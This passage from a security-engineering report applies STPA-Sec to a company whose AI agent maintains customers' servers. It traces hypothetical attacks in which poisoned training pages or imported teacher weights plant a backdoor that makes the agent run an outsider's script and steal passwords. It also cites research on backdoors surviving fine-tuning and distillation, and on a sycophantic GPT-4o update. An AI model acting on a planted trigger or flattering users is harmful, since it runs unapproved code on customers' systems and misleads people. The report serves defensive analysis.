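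Another reply is to remove the backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that this is sometimes possible if the defender knows something about the structure of the correct answers. Their methods draw on an idea called random self-reducibility, which a simple case can illustrate. Suppose the correct answers follow a function $f$ for which $f(x+r)=f(x)+f(r)$, with numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. To get the answer for $x$, the defender picks a random $r$, asks the model about $x+r$ and $r$, and subtracts:

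$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r).$$

Each question looks random by itself, so a trigger in $x$ no longer determines the model's input. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time, and the defender can reduce the error further by repeating the process and taking the most common answer. This works even if the backdoor is undetectable. However, the server company can't apply this method directly, because no comparable rule relates the right command for one broken server to the right commands for two random ones.

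### What provenance records add

Provenance records give the release manager feedback on which data, code and weights went into a version, but not on how the version behaves. They can therefore expose tampering even when nobody knows the trigger, provided the tampering left a trace and someone compares that trace with what the company approved.

A bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its datasets, base weights, adapters and software packages. If PyTorch Lightning's maintainers announce that a particular version was malicious, a manager can search the list and hold back any model trained with that version. The list is less useful when its entries are incomplete. For example, a dataset's name without a fingerprint doesn't show whether the training job read the approved copy.

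A signed training record also ties those components to one particular run. If the company adds a fingerprint of the resulting weights, the manager can check that the company approved every input and that the evaluation team tested that same file. The signature can't show that the signer recorded everything that happened during the run.

Proof-of-training schemes let a checker test a developer's account of how a model was trained. In the simplest kind, the developer commits to the data, its order, the code and a series of saved states, and the checker repeats randomly chosen segments of the run. The server company could do this internally. Other schemes use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that the developer carried out the stated calculation without revealing the data or weights. Producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training itself.

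A proof from these schemes can be valid even though the model has a backdoor. In the undetectable backdoors of 2022, the attacker uses the right data and the right procedure but tampers with the random numbers used in training. To prevent this, someone the developer doesn't control has to supply those numbers after the developer has committed to the data and code.

| Attack | Bill of materials | Signed training record | Proof by repeating segments |
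|---|---|---|---|
| The job reads a dataset nobody approved | Only with fingerprints of what the job read | Yes | Yes, if the checker uses the approved data |
| The job uses a package version later found to be malicious | Yes, after the announcement | Yes, after the announcement | Yes, if the package altered training and the checker uses clean software |
| One machine alters weights during the run | No | No | Yes, if the checker repeats an affected segment |
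| The developer manipulates the random numbers | No | No | Only if someone independent supplies them |
| An approved web crawl contains poisoned pages | No | No | No |
| Vetted annotators flip preference labels | No | No | No |
| The approved base weights contain a backdoor | No | No | No |

The last three attacks pass provenance checks because the records correctly show that the company approved the poisoned input. The records help only after someone has identified the bad input, when the company can use them to find which versions depend on it.

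Two further constraints would improve the feedback behind CA-5:

- **SC-41:** The release software must block a version unless a signed training record shows that the company approved every input and that the evaluation team tested the resulting file.
- **SC-42:** The evaluation report must state which triggers and behaviours each test or detector covers, and how often it missed them in trials on comparable models.

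Under SC-42, a report that Microsoft's scanner found no backdoor would also have to state that the scanner missed 5 of 41 fixed-answer backdoors in its developers' trials and all 18 cases of triggerless poisoning in an outside trial. It would also have to state that nobody has measured the scanner's error rate for harmful server commands.

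## From an unsafe action in development to a loss in operation

Promoting a backdoored version of the server company's agent causes no loss until the agent is working on a customer's server and runs a command the company never intended. To connect the promotion to the loss, an analyst has to join the control structure that produced the agent to the one in which it works.

### Two linked control structures

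Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, draws one control structure for a system's development and another for its operation. An aircraft manufacturer controls development and airlines control operation, but neither can make flying safe alone. The manufacturer gives the airlines the aircraft, its operating procedures, and the assumptions behind its safety analysis, and the airlines report how the aircraft performs.

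An error can pass unnoticed from one structure to the other. In Leveson's example, a typing error in a file of steering data led to the loss of a US Milstar military satellite. Each group of testers thought another group had tested the launch vehicle's software with the real file, but none had. A file of model weights also contains numbers that a program uses, but it is far too large to proofread.

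At the server company, development delivers weights, settings and standing instructions to operation, and operation sends back command logs, error rates and complaints. The company has delivered a controller, because the installed agent issues commands to customers' servers.

Leveson and Thomas list an inadequate control algorithm, the way a controller chooses its actions, among the causes of a UCA. The specification may be wrong, the implementation may not match it, or later changes may make a sound algorithm inadequate. The agent's control algorithm is mostly in its weights, and development can cause all three flaws. A reward function with no penalty for deleting backups is a wrong specification. Training on poisoned pages can produce a faulty implementation, in which the agent runs an outsider's script. Training on manuals for software that customers have since replaced leaves the agent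 with outdated rules.

An analyst who suspects that an adversary planted the flaw can look for it in the source code if the 
system is an ordinary program. If it is a trained model, the analyst has to examine the data, labels, weights and software that went into it. Better feedback during operation would not help, because the agent can read a server's state correctly and still choose the harmful command.

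The company's four hazards don't yet cover this event. H-1 describes what the model contains, and H-2 concerns the company's own machines. The operational side needs a hazard and a UCA of its own:

- H-5: an outsider's code can run on a customer's server (L-1, L-2).
- UCA-43: the agent runs a script from an unapproved source when it is maintaining a customer's server (H-5).

The hazard at the end of the development analysis then becomes a cause in the operational one:

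```
Development   UCA-7 → H-1: the model contains harmful behaviour
                       ↓ release
Operation     inadequate control algorithm → UCA-43 → H-5 → L-1, L-2
```

### Tracing the fault back

DeepSTPA follows such a chain backwards. In the emergency-braking case, Qi and colleagues start from the brake's wrong signal and work back through each hand-off between stages, from evaluation to training to the preparation of the simulator. This produces a list of possible origins. They did not trace a fault that had occurred, so their case study doesn't show how often the method would find the actual origin.

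PHASE adds causes that arise after release. Rismani and colleagues describe losses that occur because retraining, updates or new uses outpace a model's safeguards. For the server company, selling the agent to a new kind of customer can contribute to a loss as much as retraining it can. Rismani and colleagues also warn against looking for a single cause. If the sepsis alert contributes to a misdiagnosis, the cause may be a gap in the training data, a fault in the model, a doctor who misunderstands the alert, or several of these together.

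### From a poisoned page to a customer's server

Suppose the data lead admits a public documentation site as a source of training data on 3 March 2025. On 17 March an outsider edits 60 of its pages so that a model trained on them will run the outsider's script on servers that use a certain backup program. The company's crawler collects the pages three days later. The resulting agent, version 5, goes into service on 1 July, but no customer uses the backup program. In February 2026 the company trains version 6 from version 5, and in May it signs a customer who uses the program.

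| Date | Controller and action | Belief | Missing feedback | Constraint that could have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | Data lead admits the site (CA-1, UCA-7) | The site is genuine and its pages are suitable | Who can edit the pages | SC-7: limit unreviewed outside documents |
| 20 March 2025 | Crawler copies the edited pages | Every page at an approved address is approved | Whether a page has changed since the lead's review | SC-12: the corpus must match what the lead approved |
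| 14 April 2025 | Training engineer launches fine-tuning, followed by clean safety training (CA-4) | Later training removes bad behaviour | How the agent behaves when the trigger is present | SC-38: do not rely on removal without measuring it |
| 16 June 2025 | Release manager promotes version 5 (CA-5, UCA-2) | The agent will behave in use as it did in tests | Any test with the backup program | SC-42: state what the tests covered |
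| 4 May 2026 | Operations engineer deploys version 6 for the new customer (CA-6, UCA-44) | Ten months without an incident show that the agent is safe | Results from servers of this kind | SC-44: do not deploy on untested kinds of server |
| 12 May 2026 | Agent runs the outsider's script (UCA-43) | The disk is full and this command is the usual remedy | What the script does besides freeing space | SC-43: the server must refuse unapproved code |

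The company discovers the problem on 24 August 2026, when the customer reports stolen passwords.

The third step, in which the planted behaviour survives clean training, looks the weakest. Hu and colleagues did observe this, but in agents built from poisoned pretraining data. The company's pages enter at fine-tuning, where the evidence is more mixed.

The constraints in the table differ in strength. SC-38 and SC-42 only correct a false belief, and a manager under pressure could still release the agent. SC-7 and SC-12 would have kept most or all of the poisoned pages out. SC-43 would have stopped the command even if every earlier control had failed, because the server enforces it and the model's weights can't change it. SC-43 would also block legitimate software until somebody approves it, which could contribute to H-4.

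### A fault that arrives with imported weights

A second trace begins with CA-3. The company also sells a cheaper agent for small servers. It makes this agent by distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate the answers of a larger "teacher".

| Date | Controller and action | Belief | Missing feedback | Constraint that could have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2025 | Model engineer imports signed weights for the teacher (CA-3, UCA-22) | The weights match the publisher's description | How the publisher trained them | SC-22: do not import a backdoor |
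| 12 January 2026 | Training engineer distils the small model (CA-4) | The student is a new model | Its dependence on the imported weights | SC-46: record every parent, including teachers |
| 20 July 2026 | Operations engineer withdraws the versions listed under the import after the publisher reports a backdoor (CA-6, UCA-52) | No affected version is still running | The student's connection to the teacher | SC-52: keep the recall open until every descendant is safe |
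| 3 September 2026 | Small agent runs a planted command (UCA-43) | The command is routine maintenance | Where the command's code comes from | SC-43: the server must refuse unapproved code |

The teacher's backdoor first has to survive the company's own fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues showed that an attacker can prepare a backdoor to do so. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a similar result for a backdoor that leaks a model's confidential instructions. After fine-tuning on an unrelated task, the attack still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55 per cent, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model that had no backdoor before fine-tuning, so comparing the scores would give an engineer no reason to suspect a backdoor.

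Whether the backdoor then passes to the student depends on the data used for distillation. In experiments on image classifiers, *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) found that ordinary backdoors almost vanished when the student learned from clean data, even though they worked nearly perfectly in the teacher. A backdoor designed to use the same internal features as clean images did pass to the student.

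In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distilled language models using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. The planted behaviour was a fixed refusal. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, students from three model families gave the refusal in 95 to 97 per cent of triggered tests. When it came at a random position, the rate ranged from 16 to 79 per cent, depending on the family.

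Sumit and colleagues then trained students without a teacher, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and the planted refusal for the other 150. In two of the three families, these students learned the end-of-prompt backdoor almost as well. A company that replaces a backdoored teacher but keeps that teacher's answers as training data could therefore reproduce the backdoor.

Testing the teacher is also a poor substitute for testing the student. In one family, the teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in the prompt, but their students responded only when it came at the end. A test with the trigger in the middle would have detected the response in the teachers but missed it in the students.

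### What changes during the delay

In the first trace, 421 days pass between the edit and the harmful command, and another 104 pass before anyone reports a problem. The attacker loses little by waiting. In Hu and colleagues' design, the attacker can even rewrite the script after the agent is in service, without changing the model again.

The company loses information in the meantime. If it deletes crawl records after a year, it would have deleted the record of the poisoned pages 53 days before the agent ran the script. By August 2026, the data lead may have left, the documentation site may have new owners, and the evaluation team may remember only that version 5 passed.

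Leveson uses the term asynchronous evolution for a change in one part of a system without the matching changes elsewhere. The Ariane 5 rocket, for example, reused Ariane 4's navigation software but flew a different path, and was lost shortly after launch. At the server company, the evaluation tests stay the same even though the customers change.

Temporary exceptions can also become permanent. When the space shuttle *Columbia* was lost, NASA was regularly waiving more than 3,000 potentially critical failure modes, and over a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in the previous ten years. An exception that lets one useful website exceed the limit on unreviewed pages could last just as long.

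SC-45 therefore requires the company to keep the records of every data source, import and training run until the last model that depends on them has left service. A fixed period of one or two years isn't enough if each version is trained from the one before. The company must then keep the records for version 5 until version 6 and all its successors have left service, unless it starts again from an independent base.

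### One fault in many products

After a faulty pressure valve causes an incident, Leveson advises checking every other use of the same design and then correcting the process that produced it. A software company can do this only if it knows where it has used the faulty part.

Public hubs keep poor records of where models come from. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding that more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Publishers can name the base model in a field, but the hub doesn't verify the entry. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models, found that descriptions tend to become shorter and are more often generated automatically over successive generations of models. The family trees can also be several generations deep. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7 per cent of downloads go to models at least two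 derivations away from an original.

A shared base model also helps attackers who have not planted anything in it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that adversarial prompts tuned on a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts tuned on unrelated models. The paper suggests inferring a model's ancestry to audit outside suppliers, including to check whether their later updates still descend from the model they originally named.

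Comparing weights can recover some missing records. In tests on GPT-2 models, the method in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) gave quantized copies and models with LoRA adapters an ancestry score of at least 0.996, and fine-tuned or pruned copies at least 0.855. Distilled students scored about 0.002, no higher than unrelated models, because they copy a teacher's behaviour without sharing its weights. This kind of scan would therefore have missed the small agent in the second trace.

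SC-46 therefore requires the registry to list every parent of a model. The registry already records earlier versions and adapters, but it must also list teacher models and any model that generated training data or evaluated answers.

### Why use exposes what tests missed

Suppose the company runs 5,000 tests before release, and the agent then does 100,000 jobs a day on 4,000 servers. If one job in a million contains a trigger, the coverage formula gives a 0.5 per cent chance that at least one test contains a trigger, and a 95 per cent chance that at least one job does in the first month of use.

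Real use is also more varied than a test suite, and attackers can add their own triggers. Leveson describes a similar surprise with the DC-10 airliner. Its manufacturer put the chance of one kind of engine and wing damage during take-off at less than one in a billion flights, but this damage happened four times in the first few years. One occurrence should have led somebody to question the estimate.

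An event in operation becomes feedback only if somebody recognises it. At the rate above, the agent would encounter the trigger about 36 times in a year. If each event were equally likely to affect any of 400 customers with ten servers each, about 33 customers would see one strange command, and only one or two would see more. Each customer might dismiss it as a glitch. The company has to compare logs from all its customers to see the pattern.

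Incident reports also tend to describe what users can observe. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of reports to the US medical regulator in which over 80 per cent of events with machine-learning devices involved problems in acquiring data. A nurse can see that a sensor has sent no reading, but would probably take a prediction distorted by poisoned training data for an ordinary mistake.

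OpenAI had a model fault of this kind in April 2025, though not through an attack. It released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Offline tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt something was off, but no test before release measured flattery.

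### When operational data returns to training

Operation can influence the next model through user ratings and the agent's own logs. The logs can pass a fault on to that model even after the fault's source has been removed.

Suppose the server company trains version 7 in July 2026, before anyone has noticed the attack. The company starts from fresh base weights and leaves out the documentation site, which is now out of date, but adds records of version 6's successful jobs. Since May, version 6 has encountered the backup program 300 times and run the outsider's script 60 times. The scoring program counts all 60 jobs as successes because the script does free disk space. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a few dozen poisoned examples were enough to create a simple backdoor, so version 7 may learn the behaviour from version 6's logs.

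Research on image generators supports the general idea. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes an attack in which a poisoned generator produced images with hidden triggers, and a model trained on those images acquired the backdoor. According to the paper, most of this evidence concerns diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. Nobody has shown how often maintenance logs would have the same effect.

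SC-47 requires each log entry to name the version that produced it, and bars the use of logs for training until someone has checked the commands in them as well as the outcome. If the company later suspects a version, it can then find and remove everything that version wrote.

### Recall and rollback

CA-6 is the company's last control. Once a customer reports unauthorised commands, the operations engineer has to stop the harm, find every affected version and restore a safe service.

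Stopping a model is easiest when the provider runs it on its own machines. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that four providers had at least partly documented procedures for restricting access or retiring a model. OpenAI, for example, documents advance notice and a transition period before retirement. A compromised agent has to be stopped at once, without the notice that suits a planned retirement. A publisher of downloadable weights has less control, because copies may remain on other sites.

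Before deleting anything, the engineer should isolate the faulty version and save its files, logs and record of parent and descendant versions. A hurried repair can destroy the evidence needed to reconstruct the incident, according to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). The survey also treats a rollback as limited in scope until the descendants, stored memories and connected agents have passed their own tests.

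The obvious fix in August 2026, replacing version 7 with version 6, would not remove the fault, because versions 5 and 6 were also trained on the poisoned pages. Only version 4, trained before March 2025, is free of them, and it is about 18 months out of date. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o worked because the previous version predated the faulty update.

Some changes are easier to undo than others. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), a developer can remove a separate module and leave the base model as it was, but has to restore a complete earlier copy if training changed layers inside the model. If the company had trained a separate adapter on the poisoned pages, and nothing else had learned from that adapter, it could remove the adapter.

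Subtracting the bad training from the finished weights is less reliable. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) explains why, using a model that learns private facts and then goes through safety training. Let $\theta_A$ be the original weights, $\Delta_M$ the change made by the unwanted training, and $T$ the training that follows. For a small change, the final weights are approximately

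$$T(\theta_A+\Delta_M)\approx T(\theta_A)+DT(\theta_A)\,\Delta_M,$$

where $DT(\theta_A)$ describes how the result of later training depends on its starting point. Suppose the unwanted change is $(1,0)$ and later training turns it into $(0.6,0.5)$. Subtracting the original change leaves $(-0.4,0.5)$, so the model still differs from one that never had the unwanted training.

Restoring an old weights file may not restore the old service either. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a tested recovery procedure that also covers configuration, tool versions and stored memory. It also warns that some actions have side effects that can't be reversed, so developers should identify those actions before they enable an update. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, makes a similar point about forecasts that people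 have already used, and calls for a correction that names the affected versions. In the server company's case, a rollback doesn't remove the outsider's script from the customer's server or make the stolen passwords safe again, so the company has to tell the customer which version ran which commands, and when.

The UCAs for recall and rollback are:

| UCA | Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Security constraint |
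|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-48 | Withheld | The operations engineer does not suspend a version after a credible report of unauthorised commands | H-3, H-5 | SC-48: The engineer must suspend the version within a set time |
| UCA-49 | Given | The engineer rolls back to a version that contains the same fault | H-1, H-3 | SC-49: A restored version must predate the fault and pass tests with any known trigger |
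| UCA-50 | Given too early | The engineer overwrites the faulty version before anyone has saved the evidence | H-3 | SC-50: The engineer must isolate and copy a version before removing it |
| UCA-51 | Kept up too long | The engineer leaves an outdated version running after a repaired one is ready | H-3, H-4 | SC-51: Each rollback must have a deadline for replacement |
| UCA-52 | Stopped too soon | The engineer closes a recall while affected copies are still running | H-3 | SC-52: A recall must stay open until every installation of every descendant runs a safe version |

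Suspending the agent to satisfy SC-48 can lead to H-4, because it leaves servers without maintenance. The company could run version 4 with read-only access and have staff approve its commands until a replacement is ready. The replacement must start from base weights that predate or are independent of the fault, as SC-40 requires, and its training data must exclude the poisoned pages and the logs that repeat their advice.

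### A traceability table

A trace from development to operation has to include the usual links from loss scenario to UCA, hazard and loss, and also identify the version that carried the fault between the two structures. An analyst can copy the left-hand column below and fill in one new column for each trace.

| Link | Poisoned page | Imported weights |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | L-1, L-2 | L-1, L-2 |
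| Hazard in operation | H-5 | H-5 |
| UCA in operation | UCA-43, by version 6 | UCA-43, by the small agent |
| Loss scenario | Inadequate control algorithm, caused by poisoned data | Inadequate control algorithm, inherited from the teacher |
| Hazard in development | H-1 | H-1 |
| UCAs before the loss | UCA-7, UCA-2, UCA-44 | UCA-22, UCA-2, UCA-52 |
| Point of entry | Crawl of 20 March 2025 | Import of 6 October 2025 |
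| Everything that may carry the fault | Versions 5, 6 and 7; logs from version 6 | Teacher, its other descendants, its saved answers, the small agent |
| Constraints that could break the chain | SC-7, SC-12, SC-43, SC-44 | SC-22, SC-43, SC-46, SC-52 |
| People responsible | Data lead, operations engineer | Model engineer, training engineer, operations engineer |
| Records needed | Page fingerprints, training records, command logs | Import record, training records, list of parents |
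| Keep records until | No model trained on the pages or logs is in use | No descendant of the import is in use |
| Version to restore | Version 4, temporarily | None; retrain from an independent base |

An analyst investigating an incident starts with the loss and traces it back to the point of entry. If the investigation begins with a publisher or website reporting a compromise, the analyst starts at the point of entry, lists everything that may carry the fault, and checks which of the listed models are still running on customers' servers.

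## How well the method finds attacks, and what it costs

The analysis of the server company has produced 52 security constraints, but that number doesn't show whether STPA-Sec finds the attacks that matter, or whether the company could have written the same list faster with a simpler method. Evidence on both questions is limited, and little of it concerns model development.

### A wargame with drones

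The most direct test is a wargame that Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham presented for the SEI in March 2026 in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*. Two teams worked on a system in which one operator supervises a swarm of drones guarding a military base. An AI agent turns the operator's instructions into missions, and a vision model looks for intruders.

The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections. The attackers, who didn't know the design of the defenders' system, used a modified form of the method. They inferred the functions that any system of that kind must perform, such as avoiding obstacles and reporting what it detects, and then looked for UCAs they could cause. All the functions they inferred existed in the defenders' system.

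Both teams listed the same four losses and most of the same hazards. The defenders missed one hazard, a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

The attackers proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 (95 per cent) were relevant to the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21 (52 per cent). Three attacks succeeded and seven partly succeeded (48 per cent in total). In one successful attack, decoys lured a drone away from the real intruders because the drone automatically investigated anything ambiguous. STPA is meant to find flaws like this, where no component fails, but the defenders had no protection against it.

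Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks. The defenders anticipated ten, but no team attempted the same task with another method, so it isn't clear whether ten is a good result. The published counts also don't show whether the anticipated attacks failed more often than the others, which would be better evidence that the analysis helped. Some outcomes are still unsettled. For example, an attack with patterns designed to fool the vision model is recorded as needing a practical test.

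The published list contains 20 attacks rather than 21, and none of them targets training. The closest is an attempt to fill the deployed agent's memory with false alarms. The wargame therefore supports using the method on a system in operation, but only indirectly supports using it during development. The method's steps are the same in both cases, but the defenders never had to protect a dataset, a training run or a registry.

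### Comparisons with other methods

The *STPA Primer*, an introduction to the method, makes the strong claim that STPA finds every cause that other techniques find, and more. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older techniques, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, the analyst asks how each part of a system could fail.

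Twenty-one students worked in three groups. Each group analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different technique for each system.

| Technique | Mean recall | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 0.231 | 88 minutes |

"Recall" here is the number of software safety requirements written with one technique divided by the number written with all three, rather than the usual share of real problems found. The three recall figures add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the total counts every requirement the students wrote, without removing duplicates between lists.

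On that reading, students using STPA wrote 36 per cent more requirements than those using FMEA and took 23 per cent more time, a modest point in STPA's favour. This doesn't test the superset claim, because the figures don't show which requirements overlapped, and some of the extra ones may have been wrong or unimportant. The comparison also rests on nine group reports by students with little experience of safety analysis, and it concerned accidents rather than attacks.

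### Hours of work

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied STPA and FMEA to three parts of the text-to-image case: preparing the training data, combining the image model with other models, and artists' use of the product. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours applying each method to each part, not counting the interviews and workshops that supplied the information. The team did not attempt a full analysis.

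If the server company treated each of its six control actions as a part of similar size, one analyst would need 60 to 72 hours. Writing a complete set of loss scenarios and repeating the work whenever the pipeline changed would probably take longer. Spending that much time still seems reasonable for a company whose agent has administrator privileges on customers' servers.

Qi and colleagues rate both the time and the difficulty of DeepSTPA as "high", compared with "low" for plain STPA, but they give no hours for DeepSTPA. They also rate DeepSTPA as identifying hazards and causes "comprehensively", and plain STPA only "partially".

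This comparison is weak evidence that DeepSTPA finds more. Its developers rated the methods themselves, and their baseline was another team's published analysis of an emergency brake, which covered only the brake in operation. Adding development and the network's layers to the diagram was bound to produce more entries. No independent reviewer judged whether the extra entries were correct, or whether an analyst given the same extra time with plain STPA would have found them. The "high" ratings for time and difficulty are easier to believe, since they count against the developers' own method.

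### Language models as analysts

Language models could cut these costs. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early setup in which people gave ChatGPT only the names of the system and the method. ChatGPT then supplied the steps of STPA and carried them out.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, kept people more involved. They used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. Starting from 145 losses, the model generated 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. The researchers then supervised the model as it merged these into 50, and themselves chose three to design controls for. The example doesn't show whether a safety engineer would have chosen the same hazards, or found an important one missing from the 1,159.

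Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that prevents a model from skipping part of the UCA table. The tool creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and UCA type, and the model must fill in each one or explain why it doesn't apply. They ran the tool with five models on an emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system.

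GPT-4o produced an average of 45 UCAs per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. One likely reason for the difference is that each model also draws the control structure, so a model that lists few controllers has few places to look for UCAs. When Tetteh and colleagues repeated the analyses with four of the models and different random seeds, each model's number of UCAs usually varied by no more than about 12 per cent. Neither result shows which list was better, because the counts include serious and trivial UCAs alike. All five models are also well behind the best current ones.

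A model that performs the analysis is also open to attack. Someone who can edit the pipeline description could add text that steers the model away from a weakness, so the tool treats the description as untrusted input. The server company would also need to add the model to its control structure, as it did with the coding and monitoring agents.

### Ranking scenarios without probabilities

STPA-Sec doesn't estimate probabilities, so if the server company has 96 scenarios and can afford ten fixes, the company needs another way to choose which ten.

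Defenders of the method can reply that the probability of an attack would often be a guess, because the attacker chooses when and where it happens. Even estimates for accidents can be badly wrong, as the DC-10's manufacturer discovered. This is a fair criticism of relying on probabilities, but the company still has to choose.

A team deciding which constraints to implement first could start with the worst losses and prefer constraints that block many scenarios. The defenders in the wargame similarly prioritized protections that worked across several attacks. By this standard, SC-43, which makes a customer's server refuse unapproved code, would rank high because it would have stopped both of the attacks traced from development to loss. However, the number of scenarios a constraint blocks depends on how finely the analyst divides them. Splitting "someone swaps the approved file" into five routes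 would make a fingerprint check look five times as valuable. No data show that ranking constraints this way leads to better fixes.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating how likely each loss scenario is by testing a trained system under many disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise and delayed commands for a simulated delivery drone. A person still has to interpret the results. The estimates suit accidents better than attacks, because an attacker would look for the worst combination of conditions rather than an average one. For poisoning, the company could use measured rates such as Graf and colleagues' 0.13 per cent chance that a planted comment reaches the corpus, but most of the company's scenarios have no such figure.

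### Dependence on who draws the diagram

Two analysts can draw the same pipeline differently and so derive different constraints. In the earlier example, the constraints depended on whether the release manager was drawn as a person or as an account. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues likewise warn that results can change drastically depending on which part of the system an analyst chooses to examine.

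*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports how closely analysts agree when they use CAST, the related method for investigating accidents. Safety practitioners analysed a fatal collision between an automated Uber car and a pedestrian, using a finished control structure and a list of 17 contributing factors that the researchers gave them. The participants only had to assign each factor to a control or feedback link and classify the failure.

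Even with this help, one analyst typically reproduced 57 per cent of another's answers (a median hit rate of 0.57 between ten analysts), below the study's 80 per cent standard for acceptable agreement. Analysts who repeated their own work a month later reproduced 54 per cent of it on average. Tests of STPA itself have also found only weak to moderate reliability. People who have to draw their own diagrams would probably agree even less.

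The usual remedy is to have several people do the analysis and combine the results. Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found high validity for a related method when they pooled participants' analyses. The reliability study warns, however, that pooling unreliable analyses also adds false alarms. Suppose three analysts each find half of the real weaknesses, independently of one another. Together they find

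$$1-(0.5)^3=87.5\%.$$

If each also writes 20 mistaken scenarios that the others don't, the company has 60 to investigate and dismiss. That is often worthwhile in security, where one missed weakness can be enough for an attacker. Some data support this reply, though they come from a related method.

The wargame is a little more reassuring about the early steps, because two teams with different aims and different knowledge of the system still agreed on the losses and most hazards.

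### Attacks the analyst doesn't know

An analyst using STPA-Sec asks why a control action might go wrong, but may not think of an attack they have never heard of. Before *BadNets* appeared in 2017, an analyst could have written that a model might contain harmful behaviour, but would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor in a model with excellent test scores. The analyst might therefore have accepted those scores as sufficient feedback.

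A good constraint works against unknown attacks when a program can check its condition directly, as with the fingerprint check for swapped files. This is much less true of the constraint against importing backdoored weights, because the company has to know something about backdoors to judge whether a check for them works.

Another reply to the objection is to supplement the analysis with people who think like attackers, or with a catalogue of known attacks such as MITRE ATLAS. In the wargame, the attackers found 11 attacks that the defenders had not anticipated, which supports adding such people. The result also supports the objection, because the defenders had already used STPA-Sec.

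### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether STPA-Sec would protect a development pipeline better than another method. To find out, researchers could build one working pipeline, plant several compromises in it, and ask independent teams to analyse it. Some teams would use STPA-Sec, some a catalogue of attacks, and some their own experience. All would receive the same documents and number of hours. People with no stake in any method would choose the compromises.

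STPA-Sec analyses a design and doesn't search files for evidence of an attack. The fair measure is therefore whether a team writes a constraint that would have stopped or exposed the compromise, even if the team never guesses that the compromise exists. The judges scoring the constraints would not know which method each team used.

| Planted compromise | Example of a constraint that would count |
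|---|---|
| Someone edits pages on an approved site | Training may use only the stored copies that the data lead reviewed |
| Annotators collude to flip labels | Three randomly assigned annotators must judge each pair |
| A package alters the loss computation | A separate system must recompute random segments of the run |
| Someone swaps an approved model file | Deployment must compare the file's fingerprint with the tested version's |
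| The base weights contain a backdoor | The customer's server must refuse unapproved code |

The constraint "The engineer must not import a backdoor" would not count, because nobody could implement it as written. The researchers would then add the winning constraints to the pipeline and rerun the attacks. At least one compromise should use an unpublished technique, to test how well each method handles attacks the analysts don't know. A second pipeline with many sound safeguards and no planted compromises would show how often teams demand unnecessary changes.

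The number of teams is the main difficulty. Let $\sigma$ be the typical spread in scores between teams using the same method, and $\delta$ the difference between methods that the researchers want to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each method needs about

$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

teams. If both $\sigma$ and $\delta$ are 15 percentage points, that is 16 teams per method, or 48 for three methods. At 60 to 72 hours each, even one-person teams would need roughly 2,900 to 3,500 hours in total. Language models could repeat the experiment hundreds of times for far less money, but the result would describe the models' use of STPA-Sec and might not hold for human analysts.
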